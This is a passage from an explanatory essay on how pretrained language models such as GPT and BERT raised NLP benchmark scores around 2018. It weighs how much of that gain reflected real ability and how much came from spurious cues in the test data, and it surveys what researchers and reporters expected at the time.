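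Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on only the items where all five workers had agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap widened from 6.6 points to 10.2. Choosing items on which people agree is bound to favour people somewhat, but it removes many cases where the instructions were unclear.

The majority vote, by contrast, raises the human score, because five people voting usually do better than one. On *SWAG*, another test, single workers got 82.8% right and the vote of five got 88%. The human score also has sampling error. With 500 items per task, a rough estimate for the GLUE average is about one point either way, which is more than the half-point by which Microsoft's system beat the human score in June 2019.

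The comparison also depends on how many labelled examples the model is trained on. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 5,000 per task, its GLUE score fell to 75.8. It scored 70.7 with 1,000 and 68.5 with 500, the latter about the same as the best system of April 2018 had scored using all the examples. Pretraining had sharply reduced the need for labelled examples, much as Howard and Ruder had found with film reviews, but BERT still needed far more of them than the workers did.

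### The share of the headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best system's score and the human baseline (or the maximum score, if there is no baseline). A forecaster can measure an advance by the share of the headroom it closes,

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{human baseline} - \text{old score}} .$$

GPT raised the score from 68.9 to 72.8, closing 3.9 points of the 18.2-point gap, or 21%. BERT raised it to 80.5, closing 7.7 of the remaining 14.3 points, or 54%. Together they closed 64% of the original gap in six months.

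BERT's gain was about twice GPT's in raw points and two and a half times GPT's as a share of the remaining headroom. The two measures can also rank advances differently. The February version of MT-DNN added 2.2 points to BERT's score, fewer than GPT had added to its predecessor's, but those points were a third of the remaining headroom, a larger share than GPT's gain had been. As headroom shrinks, progress looks slower in raw points than as a share of headroom.

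The share of the gap each model closed also depends heavily on the ceiling. If a perfect score of 100 replaces the human baseline, GPT closed 13% of the gap and BERT closed 28% of what remained. Nobody could have calculated the share using the human baseline in 2018, because that baseline didn't exist yet.

An average can also hide which tasks a model still does worse than people. BERT trailed people by 23.5 points on RTE and by 30.8 on WNLI. Averaged over all nine tasks, those two gaps account for 6.0 of the 6.6 points between BERT and the human average. On the other seven tasks, BERT's leads over people and its shortfalls nearly cancelled out.

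WNLI, which proved decisive, uses puzzles that need everyday knowledge. In a puzzle of this kind from the SuperGLUE paper, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in a book, and the reader has to work out who "should have been more truthful". BERT scored 65.1% on WNLI, the same as a program that always gives the more common answer, and as late as May 2019 no system on the leaderboard had beaten that score.

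Then, according to Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE paper, several teams raised accuracy on WNLI to 90.4% within a few months by using rules of thumb to generate extra training data. That improvement adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average. Microsoft's GLUE score rose by 3.7 points between 24 May and 6 June, and its team seems to have been one of those that improved on WNLI. If so, machines passed the human average more because of extra training data for one 146-item test than because of any general advance.

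GLUE also includes about 1,100 expert-written examples that isolate difficulties such as double negation and don't count towards the average. They are scored with a correlation, on which guessing gets zero. The best of the designers' systems scored 0.28 in the GLUE paper, and the best score in the SuperGLUE paper is 0.42. Six NLP researchers averaged 0.80. Systems had therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between 0.28 and the researchers' score when the main GLUE score was already above the human baseline.

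### GPT task by task

OpenAI's announcement includes a table comparing GPT's results with the best earlier result on each dataset. The selection below includes all three datasets where GPT did worse.

| Dataset | Task | Earlier best | GPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammaticality | 35.0 | 45.4 | +10.4 |
| ROCStories | Choosing the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 | +8.9 |
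| COPA | Choosing a likely cause or effect | 71.2 | 78.6 | +7.4 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 53.3 | 59.0 | +5.7 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.3 | 89.9 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences | 93.2 | 91.3 | −1.9 |
| MRPC | Same meaning, news sentences | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |

OpenAI was most excited by results like the one on ROCStories, because such tasks seem to require knowledge of the world and reasoning over several sentences. But the GLUE average leaves out three of the four largest gains in this table, because ROCStories, COPA and RACE are not part of GLUE.

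GPT's losses don't follow an obvious rule. It lost on RTE and MRPC, which have small training sets, but also on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, and it did very well on COPA, which has only 400. A shortage of labelled data alone therefore doesn't explain the losses. GPT's score of 56.0 on RTE was close to random guessing. BERT reached 70.1 on the same task four months later, and the best system of July 2019 reached 86.3, so failure on a task in June 2018 was a poor guide to results on that task a year later.

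GPT was barely ahead of the best earlier specialised systems taken together. Devlin and colleagues average the best earlier results on eight GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI, and get 74.0, against 75.1 for GPT and 82.1 for BERT. Those earlier results come from different systems, each good at its own task. GPT's four-point lead on the leaderboard was over the best single entry.

### SWAG and the choice of rivals

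SWAG, the multiple-choice test about everyday situations, stayed difficult for even less time than GLUE. "SWAG: A Large-Scale Adversarial Dataset for Grounded Commonsense Inference" reported in August 2018 that the best system it tested, which used ELMo, got 59.2% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The majority vote of five crowdworkers was right on 88% of a 100-question sample, and the paper's first author, acting as the expert, got 85%. The paper concluded that "there exists a lot of headroom".

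In October, Devlin and colleagues reported 86.3% for BERT, above the expert's score and below the five workers'. These differences mean little because each human score is based on only 100 questions. Two months after the test came out, BERT had covered about 94% of the headroom.

Most of that distance reflects progress made before those two months, though. Devlin and colleagues also report a score of 78.0% for GPT. GPT had been public since June, but the SWAG paper didn't include it among the systems tested. It would have closed 65% of the headroom on the day the test appeared. So the 59.2% underestimated what existing methods could do, and a forecaster who started from it would have found BERT more surprising than it should have been.

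The apparent size of the jump also depended on the benchmark. On the first version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the best rival system had already passed the human score, by 91.7 to 91.2, and BERT raised the record by only 1.5 points. On SWAG, BERT beat the best score in the original paper by 27.1 points. The SWAG paper anticipated rebuilding the test when better systems came along, and a rebuilt version, HellaSwag, appeared in 2019.

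### SuperGLUE, a test selected for difficulty

By the summer of 2019 GLUE was near saturation, when the best systems score so close to the top of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Its designers had already prepared a replacement, SuperGLUE. They asked other researchers for task proposals, received about 30, and tested BERT and a group of people on the suitable ones. After dropping tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training, they kept eight, including RTE and a new version of the pronoun puzzles.

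BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, or 71.5 with additional training on related datasets, while the human baseline was 89.8. Part of that 18-point gap came from how the tasks were selected. Choosing tasks on which one system does badly and people do well will produce a gap even if the field is close to matching people on language tasks in general. The low starting score is therefore weak evidence of how far machines were from understanding English, and one could expect a different system to do better almost at once.

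In August 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. A chart in the slides for *DeBERTa*, a later Microsoft system, shows RoBERTa scoring 84.6 on SuperGLUE, which closed 72% of the gap. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached 89.3.

Models closed the last half-point to the SuperGLUE human baseline around the turn of 2020 to 2021. The paper *DeBERTa* (2020) reports a score of 89.9 for a single model, the first to pass the baseline, and its online listing dates this to December. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, puts Google first, with a combined system called T5 + Meena that scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and Microsoft second, with 90.3 a day later. The accounts probably differ because one gives a result from a paper and the other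 gives entries on the public leaderboard. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* counts both companies as first. Either way, models passed the baseline about 19 months after the SuperGLUE paper of May 2019, some five months longer than the equivalent period for GLUE.

Wang and colleagues had written in that paper that even the smaller gaps, of around ten points, would be challenging to close. People could reasonably disagree about whether something that took 19 months was challenging. The human baseline was also less reliable than it looked. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the designers took four of the human scores from other people's papers, and for the remaining tasks workers answered only 100 test items each. A lead of 0.1 points over such a baseline is too small to distinguish from a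 tie.

### The school science exam

NLP researchers made GLUE, SWAG and SuperGLUE to test NLP systems. School exams avoid that problem because they are written for children. In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI ran a public contest in which programs answered science questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part. The best entry got 59.3% of the questions right.

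In September 2019 the same institute announced that its own system, Aristo, had scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions from New York's Regents exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) gives both this score and the earlier one, which are the closest this section has to measurements from well before the pretraining shift and after it. One of the questions is what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts (they move more rapidly). Aristo also scored over 83% on questions for twelfth-graders, who are in their final year of school.

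The two scores are only loosely comparable, because they don't necessarily come from the same questions. The 2019 test set has 119 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers would shift the result by several points. More importantly, Clark and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half of the exam consists of questions that combine a diagram with a written answer, so passing the whole exam would have required much more.

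Within that quarter, the result seems solid. Aristo averaged 93.3% on the exams of 2017 to 2019, which weren't available when the project began, so it had not merely become tuned to its own test set. Aristo combines eight question-answering programs, and the two based on BERT and RoBERTa contributed most of its success. But the team also gave both programs relevant sentences from a large text collection and first fine-tuned them on several other sets of questions. The rise from 59.3% to 91.6% reflects all of this, along with three years of other work.

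### Several changes at once

The same difficulty affects every series of record scores. The SuperGLUE paper attributes the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computation, more data, the move from LSTMs to transformers, and methods that use the context on both sides of a word. A leaderboard records only the combined result of these changes, not how much each contributed.

The GLUE paper compares otherwise identical systems trained with and without ELMo's features, which raised the average score by 2.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the rest of the design. Devlin and colleagues report that the smaller BERT, which matches GPT in size, scored 79.6 on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI, compared with GPT's 75.1. The larger BERT, with three times as many parameters, scored 82.1, so by this comparison size accounts for 2.5 of its seven-point lead over GPT.

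The other 4.5 points come from both a different kind of pretraining and more text. To separate the two, Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT on the same text but had it read only from left to right, as GPT does. They also dropped a second exercise, in which BERT predicts whether one sentence follows another in a document. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.1% on MNLI and from 86.7% to 77.5% on MRPC. Dropping the second exercise alone lowered accuracy by half a point or less on either task, so most of the loss came from the reading direction.

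Devlin and colleagues varied BERT's size separately. As the model grew from 3 layers to 24, with some versions also wider, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI and from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC, which has only about 3,600 labelled examples. Enlarging pretrained networks had produced mixed results in earlier studies, and the researchers thought their work gave the first convincing evidence that very large models help even on very small tasks.

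## Experiments on whether higher scores meant better language ability

A network can raise its benchmark score by improving at the ability the test was designed to measure, or by finding spurious cues, the giveaway patterns of wording that Ruder warned about in July 2018. The record scores of that year don't show which happened. If the networks mostly found cues, the tests were easier to beat than they looked, and forecasters didn't miss a jump in ability.

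Researchers can check whether a high score reflects language ability or a cue in the test by altering the test so that the suspected cue no longer helps, then running the same systems again. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2019, and the systems scored much lower than they had on the original tests.

### Half of each problem

SNLI, one of the datasets Ruder considered as a possible ImageNet for language, consists of sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair, called the premise, is a photo caption. Crowdworkers read each caption and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses, to pair with it: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A system has to sort the pairs into these three classes.

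In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It used only which words and word pairs occurred. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier should do about as well as always giving the most common answer, which is right 34.3% of the time. It got 67.0% right. On MNLI, the more varied inference set in GLUE, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

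The crowdworkers had evidently fallen into habits. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the false hypothesis, a worker wrote that she is not taking money for her sticks, and for the uncertain one, that she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the dataset, negation suggests a false hypothesis, an added purpose suggests an uncertain one, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest a true one. The word "cat" also suggests a false hypothesis, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts, by-products of the way people made the data.

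Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which their classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three strong systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its success. That seems right, but a system that relied only on the classifier's cues would have got every hard item wrong. The 72.7% score is therefore also evidence of some ability beyond using those cues.

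The study appeared in March 2018, and the three systems used no pretraining beyond word vectors, so it doesn't show whether cues explain the gains from the shift to pretraining. Cues can inflate the scores of old and new systems by similar amounts, which leaves the difference between them about right. That difference is suspect only if the newer system is better at exploiting cues.

These artefacts also appear in test questions that language models write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on problems that GPT-4 wrote.

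### An argument test with the cues balanced

BERT was very good at using cues, at least on a small test of argument reasoning. Each item gives a claim and a reason, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and "People can choose not to use Google". The system must choose which of two statements connects them. In this example, the right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

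In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao trained BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task 20 times. Its best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. The result surprised them because the task seems to require knowledge of the world, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples to learn it from.

They first removed both the claim and the reason, so BERT had to choose between the two statements without seeing the argument. Its best run still scored 71%. One cue to the right answer was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contains it, and in those items that statement is the right choice 61% of the time. There were many weaker cues of the same kind.

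Niven and Kao then added a second version of every test item, with the opposite claim. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other connecting statement becomes the right answer. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't find the answer from the statement's wording alone. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median was about 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

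This conclusion is hard to dispute for those trained networks, but it is weaker as a claim about what BERT could learn, because the researchers had trained it on the original examples, where using cues improves the score. The 77% score also overstated BERT's improvement. BERT failed to learn at all in five of the 20 runs, and its median score was 71%, about the same as the average for the system that had won an earlier contest on the task.

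Six months before BERT came out, the same two researchers had already reported in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) that their own system lost relatively little accuracy when it ignored the claims. They suspected that it wasn't learning the intended task.

### The judge and the actor

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started with a guess about which shortcuts an inference system might learn, then built a test on which those shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all of its words appear there. Consider this pair:

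- The judge was paid by the actor.
- The actor paid the judge.

Every word of the second sentence is in the first, so the rule gives "follows", which is correct. Now swap the two people in the first sentence only:

- The actor was paid by the judge.
- The actor paid the judge.

The words still overlap completely and the rule still gives "follows", but this time it was the judge who paid. To get both pairs right, a system has to account for who did what to whom.

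The test, called HANS, has 30,000 such pairs made from templates. In half of them, the second sentence does follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MNLI and ran them on HANS. The table shows their results averaged over three related shortcuts.

| Percentage correct | MNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 | 2 |
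| ESIM (an LSTM system) | 77 | 99 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses grammatical trees) | 67 | 95 | 6 |
| BERT, smaller version | 84 | 97 | 12 |
| Crowdworkers | 92 | 75 | 77 |

The crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, but they made about as many mistakes on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first as on pairs where it doesn't. The systems almost always answered "follows". BERT did so a little less often than the rest, but its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object.

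Few training pairs in MNLI contradict the word-overlap rule, so training on it does little to correct a network that uses the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 pairs that contradict it and 2,158 that support it. About half of the 261 contain a negation, which the network can handle with another shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of the test.

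BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers also left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT then got all the subject-object swaps right without having trained on any. It failed completely on passive sentences if the only passive sentences it had trained on had the opposite answer. BERT apparently learned both some things about sentence structure and some new shortcuts from the extra pairs.

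McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects in tests of grammar, so it probably had the information it needed for the example of the judge and the actor but hadn't learned to use it from training on MNLI. Whether the problem is the data or the network matters to a forecaster, because researchers can add the missing examples much sooner than they can invent a better kind of network.

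### SWAG rebuilt against BERT

BERT's gain on SWAG, the test about everyday situations, was among the most striking of 2018. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, some of whom had made SWAG, investigated how BERT had achieved it.

Researchers removed the opening of each question, leaving BERT only the four possible endings. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%, a much smaller drop than one would expect if it had been working out what happens next. When they kept the opening but shuffled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. With no opening and shuffled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best ELMo system had scored on complete questions.

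The reason is that people had written the right endings and a language model had written the wrong ones. BERT could often tell them apart by style. The designers had tried to prevent this with a procedure called adversarial filtering, which works as follows:

1. Take a real opening and its real ending, for instance from a video caption.
2. Have a language model write a large number of alternative endings.
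3. Divide the questions at random into two parts, and train a classifier on the first part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the second part, replace the machine-written endings that the classifier spots easily with others from the pool.
5. Divide the questions again and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
6. Ask people to weed out machine-written endings that are actually plausible.

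For the original test, the generator in step 2 was a small LSTM, and the classifier in step 3 was a group of simple models that judged style. *SWAG* reports that the classifier's accuracy fell from 60% to near chance, which had made the test look safe. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the classifier instead, its accuracy on endings from the old generator never fell below about 75%, so the original filter had removed only the cues that weak models could detect.

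HellaSwag used GPT to write the endings and the larger BERT to filter them, and it added passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, where guessing gives 25%. A BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so what it had learned from SWAG helped little on a very similar test.

The 48-point gap overstates the distance between BERT and people, because the researchers had used BERT to remove endings that BERT found easy, and people to remove endings that people found hard. On the video captions, human accuracy was about 60% before the human checks and 94% after them. The order of the systems is more informative. An LSTM with word vectors scored 31.7%, the best ELMo system 33.3%, GPT 41.7% and BERT 47.3%. BERT came first on a test designed to be hard for it, so its advantage can't have come entirely from recognising the old generator's style.

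Zellers and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the computation used in pretraining. They extended the line and estimated that human-level accuracy would take a billion hours on a fast graphics chip of the time, or more than 100,000 years. The estimate assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware, but both were improving quickly, so it was a poor guide to when a machine would reach that accuracy.

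### Bowman's reply

By 2021 researchers routinely cited results like these as evidence of the limits of language technology. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that the field was now overcorrecting. Bowman had co-written the study of SNLI's artefacts, though he had also helped to design GLUE. He agreed that overclaiming was a real problem, and gave the example of a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in translation. But he thought many papers now implied that the best systems were much less capable than they were, which he called underclaiming.

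His main example is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD, the reading comprehension test, and measured how well systems still answered the questions. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880 (the answer is Prague), they added "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881," which resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

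None of the 16 systems used the pretraining methods of 2018, but Bowman found later papers citing the result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". He compared BERT and XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, with the system that had done best on the ordinary SQuAD questions in 2017. The bottom row of the table below adds Jia and Liang's figures for people.

| F1 score | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | One random misleading sentence | The most damaging of several |
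|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

BERT scored 6 points higher than ReasoNet on the ordinary questions, 22 points higher with a random misleading sentence added, and 25 points higher with the most damaging one. If its progress had come mainly from better use of superficial cues, we would expect its lead to be smaller with the added sentences, because they are designed to fool systems that match words. By 2019 the error rate on both altered tests was about half what it had been in 2017.

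Comparing BERT with ReasoNet makes its gains look slightly larger than comparing it with Mnemonic Reader, another 2017 system. Mnemonic Reader scored 56 with a random misleading sentence and 47 with the most damaging one. BERT's gains over it on these altered tests were 16 and 17 points, still about twice its gain on the ordinary questions.

Other experiments gave more mixed results. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) trained BERT and Mnemonic Reader on about half the usual data and tested them on a different mix of misleading passages. BERT's score fell from 82.7 to 48.8 and Mnemonic Reader's from 76.5 to 41.9, so each lost about 34 points. But in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), which tested entries from the SQuAD leaderboard, the best XLNet system scored 84.5 with a random misleading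 sentence added, within five points of the human score.

The choice of sentence also matters, because an attack designed for an old system may not work on a new one. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) chose the sentences that most reduced the larger BERT's accuracy, which fell from 82.5% to 55.9%. RoBERTa got 66.0% on the same sentences.

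Bowman had two further complaints about the evidence, one of which was that it lagged behind the newest models. Of ten papers analysing pretrained models that he picked at random from a 2021 conference, none covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Anyone reading that literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, for example, BERT does slightly worse than chance when it has few training examples, while DeBERTa gets 96%.

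Bowman also objected to drawing conclusions from absolute scores on tests made up of questions that a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) is such a test. People wrote inference problems to fool a model and kept those that did. RoBERTa scored 43.3% on the second round, hardly better than a version that saw only the hypotheses. Bowman called such scores "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". His objection applies in part to HellaSwag, but not to HANS, whose designers worked from ideas about grammar, or to the balanced argument test.

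Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" is the relation between words and things outside language. But on that definition, the argument gives no basis for predicting how well a system will translate or answer questions, and he found papers citing it as if it did. He argued that people who want to prepare for the effects of future systems need an accurate account of what present ones can do.

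### Later models on the same tests

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a model like it. This information is useful for reading the more recent results, because several of them come from small models.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. That is no better than BERT's overall score of about 55% seven years earlier. But Gemma 3 1B has only about a billion parameters and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers tested whether strengthening certain internal components would help the model with grammar, and doing so raised its score to 54.9%. The result shows that a small model can still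 fail on HANS, but it gives little indication of how the leading models would do.

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, and suggests that size may not be enough to overcome the shortcuts. That fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation, since a bigger network may learn the same shortcut if the fine-tuning data reward it.

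Ariel Marcus (2024) found in *Power in Numbers* that ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, fell from 83.9 to 29.2 on the misleading SQuAD passages, a lower score than most systems from 2017. Pretraining is evidently not enough to make a model robust. After fine-tuning on passages with four or five misleading sentences each, the same model scored over 70 on most versions of the test.

### How much of the gain survived

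The experiments show how BERT's gain on an ordinary test compares with its gain on an altered version. The table uses median scores for the argument task and BERT's average over all the pairs for HANS.

| Ordinary test and altered version | Earlier system | Gain on ordinary test | Gain on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with a random misleading sentence | ReasoNet | 6 | 22 |
| SWAG, rebuilt as HellaSwag | ESIM with ELMo | 27 | 14 |
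| MNLI, replaced by HANS | ESIM | 7 | 4 to 5 |
| Argument task, with cues balanced | LSTM with word vectors | 16 | 0 |

These figures don't give a single percentage for how much of the improvement was real, because the altered tests differ in difficulty and in what they measure. The improvement in reading comprehension looks entirely real, and the ordinary score understated it. About half of the SWAG gain carried over to a test designed specifically to be difficult for BERT, which suggests that a substantial part of that gain was also real. The small gain on HANS is weak evidence of better inference, and the argument task shows no sign of real progress.

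The two weakest results come from training data that rewarded shortcuts, and the argument task also had very few examples. Pretraining seems to have made networks much better at learning whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in their training examples, whether that was the intended ability or a shortcut such as the presence of the word "not". The 2018 jump was therefore a real advance in learning from examples, and a forecaster would have been right to take it seriously. The claims that BERT was close to human level on particular tests were much less reliable.

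## What researchers and reporters expected in 2018, and what they later recalled

Most of the experiments on spurious cues came out in 2019 or later, so in 2018 people had to judge the new language models from a few months of benchmark scores. Several said publicly what they expected next, and some have since described how that year felt to them. The recollections don't always match the earlier statements, which matters for judging how surprising the jump was.

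### Expectations before BERT

In his July essay in The Gradient, Ruder put a date on only one prediction, that within a year practitioners would very likely download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. But he wrote that most common-sense knowledge is difficult to learn from text alone, so systems would need information from other sources. He also doubted that one model could supply everything every task requires. To follow a story's characters, for instance, a model has to learn which person each name or pronoun refers to.

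OpenAI had published its expectations in its June announcement of GPT. The team had trained the model for a month on eight graphics chips, using a few thousand books, and had noticed that as the model got better at predicting words, it also got better at other tasks. Neither the hardware nor the book collection was large, so the team saw "significant room for improvement" from more computation and data. It also thought that more elaborate fine-tuning would probably bring substantial gains. It listed drawbacks similar to Ruder's: text gives an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture of the world, and some kinds of information are hard to learn from it.

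The announcement also describes some tests without fine-tuning. To classify a sentence from a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time, roughly as good as older standard methods. With fine-tuning, accuracy was 91.3%. Scores on tasks such as multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the language model improved, though a very simple older method still did better at question answering.

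In early September, Wired's *AI Can Recognize Images. But Can It Understand This Headline?* (2018) reported that Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had added ELMo to a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, making it the world's most accurate by a surprisingly wide margin. Klein said that a few years earlier he wouldn't have been sure such accuracy was possible. He also thought it was unclear how much further the approach could go.

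A larger set of opinions comes from the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning meeting held in Africa that September. In the weeks before it, the organisers of a session on NLP put four questions to experts in the field. *Frontiers in Natural Language Processing Expert Responses* (Kamper, Ruder and Gouws, 2018) collects the answers of 26 of them. The experts wrote their answers before BERT appeared, and the panel discussion at the meeting was based on them, according to the session's page on the Deep Learning Indaba site. Ruder released the full set on 11 December, in a tweet that Packt reprints, so a reader could easily mistake the answers for reactions to BERT.

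One question was about the most influential work of the past decade. The document lists the experts alphabetically, and of the first twelve, only Bernardt Duvenhage chose pretrained language models, linking to Ruder's essay. About half chose word vectors or the 2008 system by Collobert and Weston. Language model pretraining was only a few months old as a method, so few experts were likely to choose it over a decade of other work, and their answers are weak evidence that they had overlooked it.

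The answers about open problems are more informative. Isabelle Augenstein mentioned ELMo and ULMFiT among recent work on transfer learning that was only starting to catch on, and she expected many innovative papers on the subject within a few years. George Dahl wanted "steering wheels" for systems that generate text, so that people could tell the systems in ordinary language what to write or how to edit a passage. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT offered the public much of this four years later, but Dahl didn't guess when anyone would solve the problem.

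In *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP*, Ruder reported that the experts agreed that no existing model really understood language. Many thought researchers would have to build in some of that understanding because models wouldn't learn it all from data. Ruder also asked whether reading long documents required better models or just more training data. He noted that OpenAI Five, a program that plays a video game, showed how much existing methods could gain from scaling, but he considered better ways of representing context the more useful direction. He thought that training a network to predict the next paragraph or chapter of a book would probably be too inefficient.

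### The press and the end of the year

*Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence* (Metz, 2018) covered BERT for the New York Times in November, a month after BERT's release. The article quotes seven people. *Artificial Intelligence and a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence!* (Tony, 2018) reprints it in full on a university blog.

Ruder called the new systems a "wake-up call", since he and other researchers had assumed language technology had reached its limit. He now saw a great deal of untapped potential. Jeff Dean, who oversaw Google's work on AI, described BERT as a first step, "actually not all that big in terms of where we want to go". He expected more computing power to produce machines that handle language better. Jacob Devlin, who led the work on BERT, said the ideas behind it were years old and had started to work because modern hardware could process much more data.

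Bowman called the technology a step toward "still-faraway goals", such as summarising large, messy collections of information to help people make decisions. Howard thought it could help lawyers and doctors, and warned that it could also produce social media bots that pass for people.

The article's two sceptics were Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had long questioned neural networks, and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. Marcus doubted that progress would stay fast, because researchers tend to choose tasks on which they can make progress. He added that the systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose". Etzioni called this a moment of "explosive progress" but agreed that machines were a long way from human common sense, although BERT had just passed SWAG, his institute's test of it.

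News reports are imperfect evidence of what a field believed, because a reporter chooses whom to call and which sentences to print. Metz used the word "ceiling" in a paraphrase of Ruder, and the article doesn't show how many researchers had assumed there was one or how firmly. Editors can narrow the selection further. Business Standard's shortened version of Metz's article kept Howard's remarks but dropped the other six speakers, so its readers got no hint that anyone doubted the technology. A writer could also make Etzioni seem like an optimist or a sceptic by quoting only his remarks on explosive progress or only those on common sense.

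The full article also makes BERT's result on SWAG sound slightly more general than it was. It says BERT matched people on a test that it "was not even designed to take". BERT's pretraining was indeed not designed for SWAG, but Devlin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of SWAG's training questions.

In December, Ruder wrote in *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018) that pretrained language models were probably the year's most significant trend and that SWAG had been "solved unexpectedly quickly". He expected more pretraining exercises tailored to particular kinds of task, to complement word prediction, and he admired BERT's second exercise, in which the network predicts whether one sentence follows another. He also hoped for more work on neglected languages, and he thought questions about entire books and film scripts were beyond existing methods. On the last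 day of the year, he discussed many of the same topics on TWIML's podcast *AI Rewind 2018* (2018).

### Optimists and sceptics under the same rule

A reader who knows what happened can easily judge these statements unfairly, counting every hopeful remark as a successful forecast and every doubt as a failed one. Some of the doubts were about the systems of 2018 and were correct.

The table below therefore separates descriptions of existing systems from expectations about later ones. For expectations with no stated date, the cut-off is always the end of 2020, about two years after they were made. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. This cut-off was chosen in hindsight, and a later one, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, would count more heavily against the doubters.

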